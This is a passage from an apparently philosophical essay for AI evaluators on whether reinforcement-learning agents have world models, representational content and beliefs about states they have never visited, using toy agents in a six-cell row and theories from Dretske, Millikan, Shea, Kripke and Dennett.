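A model may predict everything that happens to an agent without predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment, which predicts observations for any sequence of actions, from a model of the interaction between that environment and a particular agent.

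Their example can be restated with a hidden coin. The agent can either flip the coin or leave it as it is. After each action it gets a reading of the coin, which is wrong with some fixed probability, say 10%. A reading of heads multiplies the odds of heads by 9, and a reading of tails divides them by 9. If the agent flips once, then leaves the coin alone, and every reading is heads, the probability of heads goes from 0.9 to 0.988 to 0.9986 and never stops rising. Each of these probabilities gives a slightly different prediction for the next reading. A complete model of the environment, meaning one with a separate internal state for each distinct set of predictions, therefore needs infinitely many states.

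Now let a simple controller choose the actions. It flips, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is heads, it holds once more, and then it starts again. It never holds more than twice in a row, so only five situations arise:

| Situation | Next action | Probability of heads now | Probability that the next reading is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to start again | Flip | Makes no difference | 0.50 |
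| Flipped, read heads | Hold | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Flipped, read tails | Hold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Read heads, held, read heads | Hold | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Read tails, held, read heads | Hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Baltieri and colleagues add a sixth state, with no exit, for every action that the controller would not take at that point. For a third hold, the model therefore indicates only that the action falls outside the agent's behaviour, not what it would reveal. The model predicts everything that does happen as well as the infinite model does.

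They conclude that a compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour need not be a model of the environment. The agent that never turns right in the corridor is a simpler example. The smallest model that predicts all its experience leaves out the green room, and no test on that experience could reveal the omission.

These are mathematically minimal models, not trained networks, and Baltieri and colleagues leave the analysis of trained systems to future work. A network has no dead-end state, so it will output some number for a third hold, and the accuracy of that number depends on how the network generalises. Counting states also makes the full model seem more complex than it is. The rule "multiply the odds by 9 or divide them by 9" covers infinitely many cases with only one changing number. The Sokoban agent's rule for extending routes was of this sort. A compact model can therefore include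 things the agent never does, although it may leave them out.

This is compatible with the theorem about general agents. An agent that must pursue every possible goal has some reason to take every action in every state, so its behaviour covers the whole environment. The coin-flipping controller, by contrast, has one routine. Most trained agents lie in between, and an evaluator should expect their models to be less detailed for states they never visit in pursuing their goals.

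### Content, not format

These results don't settle what makes something a model. The leading proposal among philosophers is that models are structural representations, and so differ from other representations in their format. A map is the standard example, because the relations between its parts mirror the relations between the places. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021), Patrick Butlin defends an alternative drawn from work in artificial intelligence, that models differ from other representations in what they represent.

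The contrast between model-free and model-based agents makes it plausible that what a network represents depends on the information it carries rather than its form. A network that outputs values and one that outputs next states can have the same layers, the same kind of weights and the same training algorithm, but the first carries information about how much reward to expect and the second about what an action leads to. If you printed an agent's values on a floor plan of its maze, with each number in its cell, the result would look like a map, but a reader couldn't learn from the numbers where any action leads.

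A defender of the structural view could reply that structure counts only if the agent uses it. The values on the floor plan would then fail the test, because the agent never uses their arrangement to get from one to the next. This narrows the disagreement, but a plain list of transitions remains a difficult case, because an agent can plan with it even though it looks nothing like a map.

If Butlin is right, an evaluator studying the agent in the corridor should look for an internal state that represents what turning right would lead to, in whatever form, rather than for a miniature of the maze. In the Sokoban agent, the evidence of a model is that the weights carry information about where a push leads. The grid layout of its route channels isn't evidence by itself, because the designers gave every channel a number for each square before training began. Whether a pattern of activity represents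 an outcome or only varies with it depends on what gives an internal state its content.

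## Decide whether the internal state is about the unvisited state

The content of an internal state is what the state is about and how it represents that thing as being. Philosophers still don't agree on what gives a mental state its content, according to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). The main theories agree that correlation is not enough to give an internal state content, but they disagree about states an agent has never visited.

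### What correlation leaves out

The simplest theory, that an internal state represents whatever causes it, can't account for mistakes or for thoughts about absent things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If her "cat" state represents whatever causes it, then it represents cats or crumpled paper, and she has made no mistake. Nobody could ever misrepresent anything, because every apparent error would add to what the state represents. Similarly, talk of a friend's childhood dog may remind her of her own childhood cat, but her thought is about the cat, not the talk that caused it.

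An internal state misrepresents when its content doesn't match its target. The target is the thing the state is aimed at on a given occasion, here the paper, and the content is what the state represents that thing as, here a cat.

When the agent first enters cell 2 of the six-cell row, no past encounter can have linked an internal state to that cell, but the agent's current input makes the internal state about cell 2. Past experience only has to supply a content that could apply to many cells, such as "worth 0.634". When the agent is elsewhere, something other than its current input has to make the internal state about cell 2.

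Most of the theories below explain content through function. A heart thumps as well as pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, and a damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. Similarly, an internal state can have the function of matching some condition in the world and still fail to match it, so these theories allow for error. Functions usually come from history. A heart's function is to pump because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Unvisited states are a hard case because the agent's history contains no encounter with them.

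The straight-line agent always moves right, so its values have not affected what it does. Suppose that before each episode we now give it the number of its starting cell and an offer of a sure reward, and it plays only if its value for that cell is higher than the offer. In training, the starting cell is always one of 3 to 6, and the fitted line is the same as before. An evaluator then gives it 2 as the starting cell and offers 0.5. The agent's value for cell 2 is 0.634, so it plays. Without a trap, this is the right choice. With a trap, it leaves the agent 0.5 worse off than taking the offer. We still have to determine what the 0.634 represents.

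### What learning recruited the state to do

In Fred Dretske's theory, an internal state R indicates a condition C if, under the right background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, it no longer indicates that. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and learning can give it that function.

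Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state. Pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to control pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets. Through learning, the state has come to function as an indicator of red pellets, so if a red bead later triggers it, the bird has misrepresented the bead.

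Once training has settled, the straight-line agent outputs 0.724 only for cell 3. By Dretske's definition, this output indicates that the starting cell is cell 3, that the reward will come on the fourth move, and that the return will be 0.729. The return is the best candidate for the output's content, because training adjusted the weights by comparing outputs only with returns.

The output 0.634 is a harder case because it belongs to none of the trained cells. If learning had to recruit each output separately, 0.634 would represent nothing, and a trap in cell 2 couldn't make it false. But Dretske also describes systems whose function is to indicate a magnitude, which enter a different state for each of its values. Part of the visual system might represent the tilt of a line this way. Presumably it could represent a tilt of 37.2 degrees even if no earlier line had that tilt. If the agent's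 output works the same way, it represents the return from cell 2 as 0.634, which is slightly too low without the trap and far too high with it.

The second reading fits the agent better, because training adjusted two weights that all the cells share and never adjusted an output on its own. But we still need a reason to extend the scale beyond the cells where training tested it. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues more generally in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

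Dretske worried about a different problem, which is how to tell whether an internal state is about a thing or about the signal used to detect it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented the water above if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The straight-line agent raises the same difficulty. Its only source of information about its cell is the number it receives, so one could claim that its output is about the number and not the cell. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, a requirement he later relaxed. A robot that could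 learn to recognise a room by its door, its echo or its smell would meet this requirement, but the straight-line agent would not.

### A rule that covers new signals

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash represents danger, even if many splashes were false alarms. Splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough to explain why beavers still respond to them.

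Her theory readily accounts for new signals. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle and duration of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. A dance can indicate a place that no earlier dance has indicated, because the rule that led earlier bees to nectar assigns a place to every combination of angle and duration.

Millikan (1990) makes the same point in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* with the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females. To do so, it must turn by the angle of the female's image on its retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the fly is supposed to turn 130 degrees, even if no hoverfly has ever received exactly that image.

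In the straight-line agent, the consumer is the step that compares the value with the offer. This step earned more reward in training because the values were close to the returns. The rule that an output of x goes with a return of x explains this success, and it assigns a return of 0.634 to the output for cell 2. Millikan's theory thus gives the output the same content as the magnitude reading of Dretske, and it explains how a new output can have that content.

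A trained agent learns its rule rather than inheriting it as the hoverfly does. Millikan uses the example of rats to extend her account to learning. Rats avoid any taste that was followed by illness. A learned purpose can be new, because a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding soap even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. It can also be misguided, because the rat acquires this purpose even if an infection made it ill and soap is harmless to rats.

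The agent's training algorithm corresponds to the rat's inherited rule. Together with the returns from cells 3 to 6, it yields a derived rule: output 0.4534 + 0.0903s. The agent follows this rule perfectly in cell 2, with or without the trap. But the derived rule's purpose is to make outputs match returns, and with the trap it fails to do so. An evaluator who checks only that the agent computed the formula correctly will miss this failure.

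An agent with a table poses a problem for the theory. Its entry for cell 2 is still the initial 0, but the comparing step would treat that 0 like any other entry and accept every positive offer. In a 1989 paper, Millikan held that how a representation is produced makes no difference to its content. On that view, the untouched 0 represents a return of 0, though nothing the agent experienced put it there. It seems better to require that the producer also performed its function. An agent that has never updated an entry has not estimated anything with it, just as a hoverfly that the wind happens to blow round to the correct angle has not exercised its ability to turn. This requirement also distinguishes the untouched 0 in the tic-tac-toe table from a 0 that the agent learned over many drawn games, which would represent a draw.

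Millikan's theory has another consequence that some philosophers reject. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped kimu escape the snorf. On Millikan's theory the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, not red, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, but Millikan accepts it.

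The CoinRun agents, which ran past a moved coin to the end of the level, are a real case of the same kind. Suppose some internal state responded to the right-hand end of the level and made the agent run there. In training, this earned reward because the coin was there. If the benefit determines what the state represents, it represents the coin's location, and does so falsely once someone moves the coin. If the cause determines what it represents, the state correctly represents the end of the level, and the agent has merely learned to go to the wrong place. Both descriptions fit the same network and behaviour, so an evaluator who reports that the agent misrepresents the coin's location has assumed that the benefit determines content.

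### Relations the agent exploits

Shea holds that what an internal state represents depends on the relations the system exploits to perform its task. A task here is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. The relations can be correlations, or they can be correspondences between an internal structure and a structure in the world.

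The straight-line agent's task is to collect more reward by accepting the right offers. It succeeds in training because its outputs correlate with returns in cells 3 to 6. Each extra move before the exit reduces the return by a tenth, and this alone explains the correlation. Without the trap, the same explanation covers cell 2, so it seems natural to extend the content to that cell. The explanation fails there when the trap is present, but the relation that made training succeed had already fixed the content, so the agent misrepresents the cell.

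Theories based on structure appeal to matching relations. A set of internal items matches a set of things in the world if we can pair them so that two internal items stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in a corresponding relation. A map can therefore match a place its user has never visited, as long as the dot for that place stands in the right relations to the rest of the map.

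The agent's outputs rise by 0.09 from each cell to the next, matching the even spacing of the cells. The returns rise unevenly, by 0.073, 0.081, 0.090 and 0.100 from cell 2 onwards. Judged by structure alone, the outputs therefore correspond better to the cells' positions than to their returns. But the agent uses its outputs to judge offers, so we shouldn't conclude that it represents positions instead of returns. Because structure alone doesn't settle what is represented, Shea also requires that the system exploit the correspondence. One of his cases is the map-like activity in a rat's hippocampus, where links between neurons that respond to neighbouring places help the rat choose a route.

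How the agent uses its values also affects how much they represent. If the agent never received offers and just had to choose between two starting cells, only the order of its values would matter. The value 0.634 might then represent only that cell 2 is worth less than cell 3, which is still true with the trap. But an agent that has to weigh cell 2 against a sure reward of 0.5 also relies on the amount, and the trap makes the amount wrong.

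### One history, many rules

All these answers assume that there is a fact about which rule the agent's outputs are supposed to follow. Saul Kripke challenged this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added 68 and 57, or any other numbers as large as 57. She expects the answer to be 125. But every sum she has done so far also fits a different rule, "quus":

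x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

If she meant quus by "plus" all along, she should now answer 5. Her past answers can't settle whether she meant addition or quus. Any instructions she gave herself can't settle it either, because they also have to be interpreted, and past uses of them fit many interpretations.

We can define the "quvalue" of a cell as its return for cells 3 to 6, and as 0.4534 + 0.0903s for any other cell s. Each training output was exactly as close to the quvalue as to the value. If the outputs are supposed to match quvalues, 0.634 is correct for cell 2 whatever is in it, and the agent can't be wrong about any cell it has not visited. This goes further than the familiar point that many formulas fit the same data, which makes it uncertain what a learner will output, because here we know the output and are asking what would make it correct.

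The agent's mechanism settles which function it computes, but not which outputs are correct. The agent multiplies and adds in the same way for every cell, and no part of it checks whether the cell number is below 3. But if the mechanism set the standard, every output would be correct by definition, including 0.634 for a cell with a trap. Kripke argues similarly that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too large for any brain to handle, so what someone would answer doesn't determine what she ought to answer. The mechanism does show that the agent uses the same weights in cell 2 that training shaped in cells 3 to 6.

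Millikan's reply appeals to biological function. Suppose no male hoverfly in history ever met an image moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful pursuit then also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which is the ordinary rule plus an instruction to do nothing at those speeds. But the added instruction plays no part in explaining why hoverflies caught females, just as the colour of a fur-lined red coat plays no part in explaining why it keeps its owner warm. Millikan concludes that the fly is supposed to follow the ordinary rule, and that this would be so even if every hoverfly had a blind spot at those speeds and never reacted.

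The exception for unvisited cells in "quvalue" is just as unnecessary. Training kept the weights because they brought outputs close to returns, and adding "except in cells 1 and 2" explains nothing further. Like the blind spot, a straight line's inability to fit both the trap and the other cells doesn't change the fact that the agent's outputs are supposed to match the returns.

Millikan acknowledges that this reply assumes "value" really is the simpler property and "quvalue" the one with something added, and so that some properties are natural and others artificial. The reply also helps only when one rule is the other plus a clause that isn't needed to explain past success. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are both ordinary rules, and neither contains the other. One can favour the coin because the game rewarded reaching it, but an explanation of why running right succeeded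 must mention that the coin was at the right. Kripke's problem is therefore easier to answer for artificial rules like quus than for the ambiguities that real training leaves.

A third reply is to choose the simplest rule that fits the history. But which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary. Someone who started with "quvalue" as a basic term would have to define "value" as quvalue with an exception for cells 1 and 2. The formula 0.4534 + 0.0903s is also simple, but using it as the standard would make the agent infallible. An evaluator can sensibly try simple rules first when looking for the rule the outputs are supposed to follow, but a rule's simplicity doesn't make it the correct one.

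Function gives the best answer of the three for the agent's value output, because training explicitly compared that output with returns. Features deep inside a network have no such explicit target.

### Whether training gives a system functions

The appeal to function requires that artificial training can provide functions. Butlin argues that it can. Combinations of weights persist in training because of their effects, as traits do in natural selection. Both processes involve an entity whose features can change, an environment that supplies its inputs and is affected by its outputs, and feedback that determines which features remain.

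Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In a standard example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore relies on Shea's narrower idea that learning from feedback resembles natural selection in building complex abilities that produce outcomes robustly. This is a reasonable basis for attributing functions to trained networks, though Butlin admits the analogy is imperfect.

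On his account, reinforcement learning can also give a system goals. AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, has the function of classifying images but no goal, because its outputs in training don't affect which image comes next. A deep Q-network playing Atari games learns to take actions for the sake of later rewards, so it has a goal, and it keeps that goal if engineers stop its training. By this standard the straight-line agent has functions but no goals, because it fits recorded returns much as AlexNet fits labels, and its decisions about offers don't lead to further decisions. Its values can still have content, because the theories above require only functions.

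Butlin says that his paper is not about representation, and something can have a function without representing anything, as a heart does. But his account suggests checking whether feedback ever acted on the features that produce the output in an unvisited state. It did for the straight line, because both weights changed in response to returns, but not for the table's entry for cell 2. In a large network, the answer may differ from unit to unit. Suppose a ReLU unit becomes active only when the walls are green, and no training image had green walls. Its output was always 0 during training, so the errors never altered the weights leading into or out of it, and training did not stabilise it for whatever it does in the green room.

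Training shapes some features only indirectly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, considers a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The model was trained only on lists of moves, yet probes could read the board from its activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The paper argues that this training still counts as the kind of selection that theories like Millikan's require. An internal model of the board could owe its function to its contribution to good predictions, just as a heart valve owes its function to its contribution to pumping. This is harder to establish than it is for a value output, since one has to show that the network predicted well because this activity matched the board.

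A theory based on history also has a consequence that many people will find hard to believe. If someone typed in the weights 0.4534 and 0.0903 by accident, the resulting network would accept and refuse the same offers as the trained agent, yet its outputs would have no function and hence no content. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of a human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent. On such a theory, weights alone can't establish what a network represents, so an evaluator also needs to know where they came from.

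### Explaining action without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, doubt that explanations of action need content. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of a person chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. Hutto and Myin hold that her action is directed at the leaf but that she does not represent it. They argue that nobody has satisfactorily explained how states with content drive action, and that we should instead talk about reactivating and re-enacting earlier responses.

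Rusanen and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning explains action with representations of possible future outcomes, which have no existing target. These representations include value estimates and forward models (which predict how the environment will respond to actions). Rusanen and colleagues contrast them with the enactivists' notion of representation, which they think is modeled on perception and limited to reporting how things are. Nothing in the present environment has to trigger value estimates or forward models, and their success depends on reward rather than on describing the world accurately. They let an agent evaluate an action it has never tried, which a record of past successes alone would not allow.

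If this is right, never having encountered cell 2 is no special obstacle, because every prediction is about something that has not happened yet. But the argument works better for planners than for model-free agents. The straight-line agent outputs 0.634 as a direct response to its current input, the number 2. An enactivist can describe this as a trained readiness to respond that happens to extend to a new input, and that description leaves out nothing about how the agent works. Rusanen and colleagues allow that non-representational responses may be enough for a creature as simple as a fly.

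The planner is harder for Hutto and Myin to explain. It compares a route from cell 5 to cell 2 with a route to the exit, and rejects the first without taking it. It has no earlier response to cell 2 to re-enact. The Sokoban agent that marked an unworkable route and then replaced it raises the same difficulty. A full causal description of the weights and activity would predict every move, as Hutto and Myin could still insist, but it wouldn't explain why the same activity leads to success in one level and failure in another. That depends on whether the predicted pushes match what the boxes would do.

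Rusanen and colleagues also go too far in separating these representations from accuracy. A reward does not describe anything, but a value estimate can be right or wrong about the return, and a forward model can be wrong about where an action leads. They further hold that forward models represent the formal environment specified for the algorithm, not physical objects. This distinction makes no difference for the six-cell row, which is itself a formal environment. For a robot in a real corridor, however, it would mean that the model's prediction is about a specification that may not include the trap, and an evaluator would have to check separately how well the specification fits the corridor.

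They also don't meet the enactivists' main demand, which was to explain how such states get their content. They concede that no suitable philosophical account of these representations exists yet, but argue that the science already relies on them. That is a good reason to look for an account, but it doesn't provide one.

### Three agents and cell 2

The planner needs something to make cell 2 its target while it is in cell 5. The evaluator did this for the straight-line agent by supplying the number, whereas the planner does it itself through its imagined rollout.

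The planner's internal state for cell 2 may never have occurred before, so it would have no content under a theory that gives content only to whole states with a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns. If someone now does, her desire as a whole has no history, but it can get its content from her concepts of carrots, trees and dancing, which do. The planner's state can likewise get its content from a starting cell and a rule for moves, both of which were tested elsewhere in training. A state built this way can also have definite content without being about anything real. The same parts combine into "cell 0", which doesn't exist, much as the ideas of a horse and a horn combine into the idea of a unicorn.

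The verdicts below concern the table's untouched 0, a model-free network (such as the straight line) given cell 2 as input, and a planner that predicts cell 2 from cell 5.

| Theory | Table learner | Model-free network | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No, because learning never recruited the entry | Yes, if learning recruited the output to indicate a magnitude | Yes, if content can be built from recruited parts |
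| Millikan | Only if the consumer alone fixes content | Yes, by the rule that links outputs to returns | Yes, by the rule that links predictions to outcomes |
| Shea | No, because success in training never depended on the entry | Yes, if the correlation it exploits carries over to new cells | Yes, if it exploits the links between predicted cells |
| Structural match | No, any match is luck | Yes for the order of the returns, roughly for their size | Yes, including how cell 2 connects to other cells |
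| Hutto and Myin | No | No, only a trained readiness to respond | No, but this is their hardest case |

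## Decide whether the agent has beliefs about the unvisited state

An internal state can be about cell 2 without being a belief about cell 2. A person can hope, doubt, imagine or believe that a bus is late, and each of these attitudes is about the same bus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. Such a belief can be as ordinary as the belief that one has a head, and it doesn't require conscious thought.

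When the planner in cell 5 imagines moving left three times, it has an internal state for cell 2, but it doesn't take itself to be in cell 2. At most, it believes three moves to the left would lead there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, so someone who believes it is raining relies on this when deciding what to do. The planner relies on its rule that "left" lowers the cell number by one, while cell 2 is only one of the possibilities it considers.

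Philosophers disagree about what counts as a belief. Some require a stored representation that plays the right role, while others require only a disposition to act in certain ways. A third group holds that an agent has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour. Many also expect beliefs to combine with desires and with one another.

### Stored representations

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content, ready for use in relevant inferences and in deciding how to achieve goals. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H₂O. If someone asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to answer.

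Language agents work almost exactly this way. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe them as language models inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent keeps its observations in a file of English sentences, and the program passes the important ones to the language model when the agent plans its day. If a neighbour mentioned that the café was closed, an agent could store that sentence and make other plans without ever having visited the café. For a representationalist, this would be a very clear case of a belief about an unvisited place. The main doubt is whether the sentence would guide the agent consistently. Small changes in wording can change what a language model does, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that such models have beliefs.

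The straight-line agent stores nothing comparable. It uses the same two weights for every cell. It computes the value 0.634 only when it receives the number 2, and loses that value at the next input. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a language model's lasting representations, in its weights, from its passing ones, in its activity. By that distinction, the straight-line agent has no stored belief specifically about cell 2, though it might have a passing one while it judges an offer.

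Some representationalists think that beliefs are more like maps than sentences. If you move a mountain north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis. With a list of sentences, you would have to work out each change separately. Function approximation resembles the map, because an update on cell 3 automatically changes the value of cell 2. But according to the encyclopedia, the map view risks attributing too many beliefs, and beliefs that are too specific. The straight line has this problem in an extreme form. It gives a value of 0.453 to cell 0, which doesn't exist, so having a value for a cell can't be enough for having a belief about it.

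Dretske thinks that having beliefs requires a network of representational systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. The magnetic bacteria he discusses therefore have no beliefs. The straight-line agent learned, and its output guides its decisions, but it has only one representational system. Dretske considers how rich the network must be largely a matter of terminology, so on his view there may be no deep fact about whether a borderline case like this agent has beliefs.

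### Dispositions to act

Dispositionalists care much less about what is inside the believer. On the traditional version of their view, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

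The straight-line agent meets this condition for cell 2. It plays when the sure reward is 0.63 and takes the reward when it is 0.64, as if it believed the cell was worth about 0.634. A dispositionalist can attribute this belief before anyone makes an offer, because a disposition can exist without being triggered, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on some theories of this kind, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals.

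This may attribute beliefs too readily. The table learner, whose entry for cell 2 is an untouched 0, accepts every positive offer and so acts as though the cell were worthless, but it is hard to accept that it believes this when it has learned nothing about the cell. One reply is that beliefs also involve dispositions to respond to evidence. If a tic-tac-toe program averages its results, a first win moves an untouched 0 to 1, but moves a 0 learned from 99 draws only to 0.01. The two entries lead to the same choice before the win and to very different choices after it. With a fixed learning rate, however, both entries would move by the same amount, and this difference would disappear.

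The optimistic agents in the grid world raise another problem, because they acted as though every unvisited state were a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a condition that might exclude such cases. A marionette can behave in complicated ways, but it has no beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The programmers chose the optimistic values, so the expectation that new places are worth visiting seems to be theirs. The comparison is imperfect, since a programmer doesn't choose each move as a puppeteer does.

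A standard objection to dispositionalism is that no belief leads to a particular action by itself. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire together. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. When an agent does something unexpected in a new state, more than one combination of beliefs and desires may therefore explain it. A CoinRun agent that runs past the moved coin may want the coin and believe it is at the end of the level, or it may want to reach the end and have no false belief at all. Its later behaviour could help to decide between these explanations. People who don't find something where they expected it usually look elsewhere, so an agent that reached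 the end and turned back to search would be more likely to have wanted the coin.

The other standard objection is that some beliefs hardly affect behaviour. An American who never leaves home may believe there is a church in Nice, although nothing she does depends on it. Similarly, an agent that never turns right could have a belief about the green room that hardly affects what it does. The dispositionalist can appeal to what the agent would do once inside the room, but, as with the behavioural tests, that may not reveal anything it believed in the corridor.

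Dispositionalists don't have to give a yes-or-no answer. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, among the dispositions that make up a belief. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he counts a system with only some of these dispositions as a borderline case of a believer. That seems to fit an agent that acts appropriately in an unvisited state but does nothing else a believer would do.

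### The chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeats a chess programmer's criticism of a rival program, that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to anyone playing against the program. The program contains many explicit representations, but none of them means "get the queen out early". The habit results from how the program's parts work together.

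Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well this way, and explain it better than by treating the system as a physical object or a piece of engineering. He concludes that a belief need not correspond to any separate item inside the believer.

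On this view, generalisation to unvisited states is not a special problem. The program will presumably bring its queen out early in openings it has never played, so one attributed belief applies to many new boards. But this belief is about how to play rather than about any particular one of those boards.

Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a mind may follow rules it does not represent, but must represent the things its thoughts are about. For a chess program, these would include the positions it examines. The reply fits the Sokoban agent, since its activity marked particular future pushes while its rule for extending routes was in the weights. A habit can also have an identifiable source inside the network even if no rule for it is written there. Leela's preference for safe moves is rather like the rival program's preference for an early queen,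 and Sandmann and colleagues counteracted Leela's by adjusting the network's activity.

The intentional stance helps more with some agents than with others. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* argues that we gain nothing by attributing goals to a pocket calculator, but can sometimes understand a chess program better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. The straight-line agent is closer to the calculator, since anyone who knows its formula can predict every decision without mentioning beliefs. The networks of Brown and Young's maze agents were far too complicated to predict by reading their weights, but preference scores predicted most of each agent's choices. This supports attributing preferences to the agents, though the only belief we seem to need to attribute with them is that each object is where the agent sees it.

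*Discovering Agents* turns Dennett's idea into a test. On this proposal, agents are systems that would act differently if they knew that the world worked differently. A mouse that runs left for cheese would stop if it knew that running left no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Because the test depends on what the agent knows, an evaluator who secretly puts a trap in the unvisited cell 2 shouldn't expect the agent to adapt. Neither a mouse nor a person would adapt to a change that left no evidence. She has to give the agent evidence of the trap and see whether the agent uses it.

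### Beliefs nobody has considered

Someone who has never been to Lisbon would agree at once that it has more than ten front doors. She seems to have believed this all along, although she had never thought about it. She would also agree that it has more than eleven, more than twelve, and so on for thousands of numbers. It is implausible that she stores a separate representation for each.

Philosophers call these tacit beliefs. A representationalist can say that she stores a few facts, such as that Lisbon is a large city, and tacitly believes whatever obviously follows from them. Or he can say that she had no belief about the doors until someone asked, only a readiness to form one. A person can be ready to form a belief without already having it. Anyone who can multiply is ready to conclude that 37 × 43 is 1,591, but few people believed it before doing the sum. Anyone with good eyesight is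 ready to form a belief about the colour of a stranger's coat, but has none before seeing it.

A value that an agent computes on arrival can resemble either the coat or the doors. An agent that recognises a button when it sees the green room needed the image to do so, so in the corridor it had no belief that the button was there. The straight-line agent needs only the cell's number. Its weights already contained everything else that determines its answer, which it computes with one multiplication and one addition.

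Easy calculation is still not enough for a tacit belief. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed can use that belief wherever it is relevant, so she takes another road before she reaches the bridge. The straight-line agent can't use its value for cell 2 until someone supplies the cell's number, so it is only ready to form an estimate. A planner with the same two weights can use that value in cell 5, when it decides which way to go, so it has something that works much more like a tacit belief.

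An evaluator can check this difference by changing the value for cell 2 alone. If she raises it from 0.634 to 1.3, three moves to the left score 0.9³ × 1.3, or 0.95, more than the 0.9 for leaving by the exit, so the planner in cell 5 turns left. The straight-line agent behaves the same until she offers it cell 2 as a starting cell.

A dispositionalist could say that both agents believe something about cell 2 and that the planner has more of the relevant dispositions. Even on this reasonable view, the output on arrival is a poor test of belief. A more informative test is whether what the agent would compute in the unvisited state affects its behavior elsewhere.

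### Combining beliefs with desires

A value of 0.634 combines what will happen in cell 2 and how good it would be into one number. People can usually separate the two. A traveller who learns that her train goes through Lyon can use this information whether she wants to visit Lyon or avoid it. Butlin mentions the idea that part of the function of desires is to motivate action in combination with beliefs. A learned value fills the roles of both belief and desire.

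Dung adopts conditions for belief that Newen and Starzak proposed in 2022. The system's informational states must be sufficiently separate from its motivational states, and able to combine with different motivations and with each other. They must have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects, properties or substances. The system must also be able to classify new information and use it to revise its states.

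To test for separation, an evaluator can change the agent's reward. In the six-cell row, suppose leaving by the exit now earns nothing and entering cell 2 earns a reward of 1. If she gives the planner this new reward rule and has it plan from predicted rewards alone, three moves left from cell 5 score 0.9², or 0.81, and a move to the exit scores nothing. The planner immediately heads for cell 2, although it has never been there. The straight-line agent's values will keep rising towards the exit until new experience changes them. Its 0.634 contained no information about cell 2 that could be used for a different goal.

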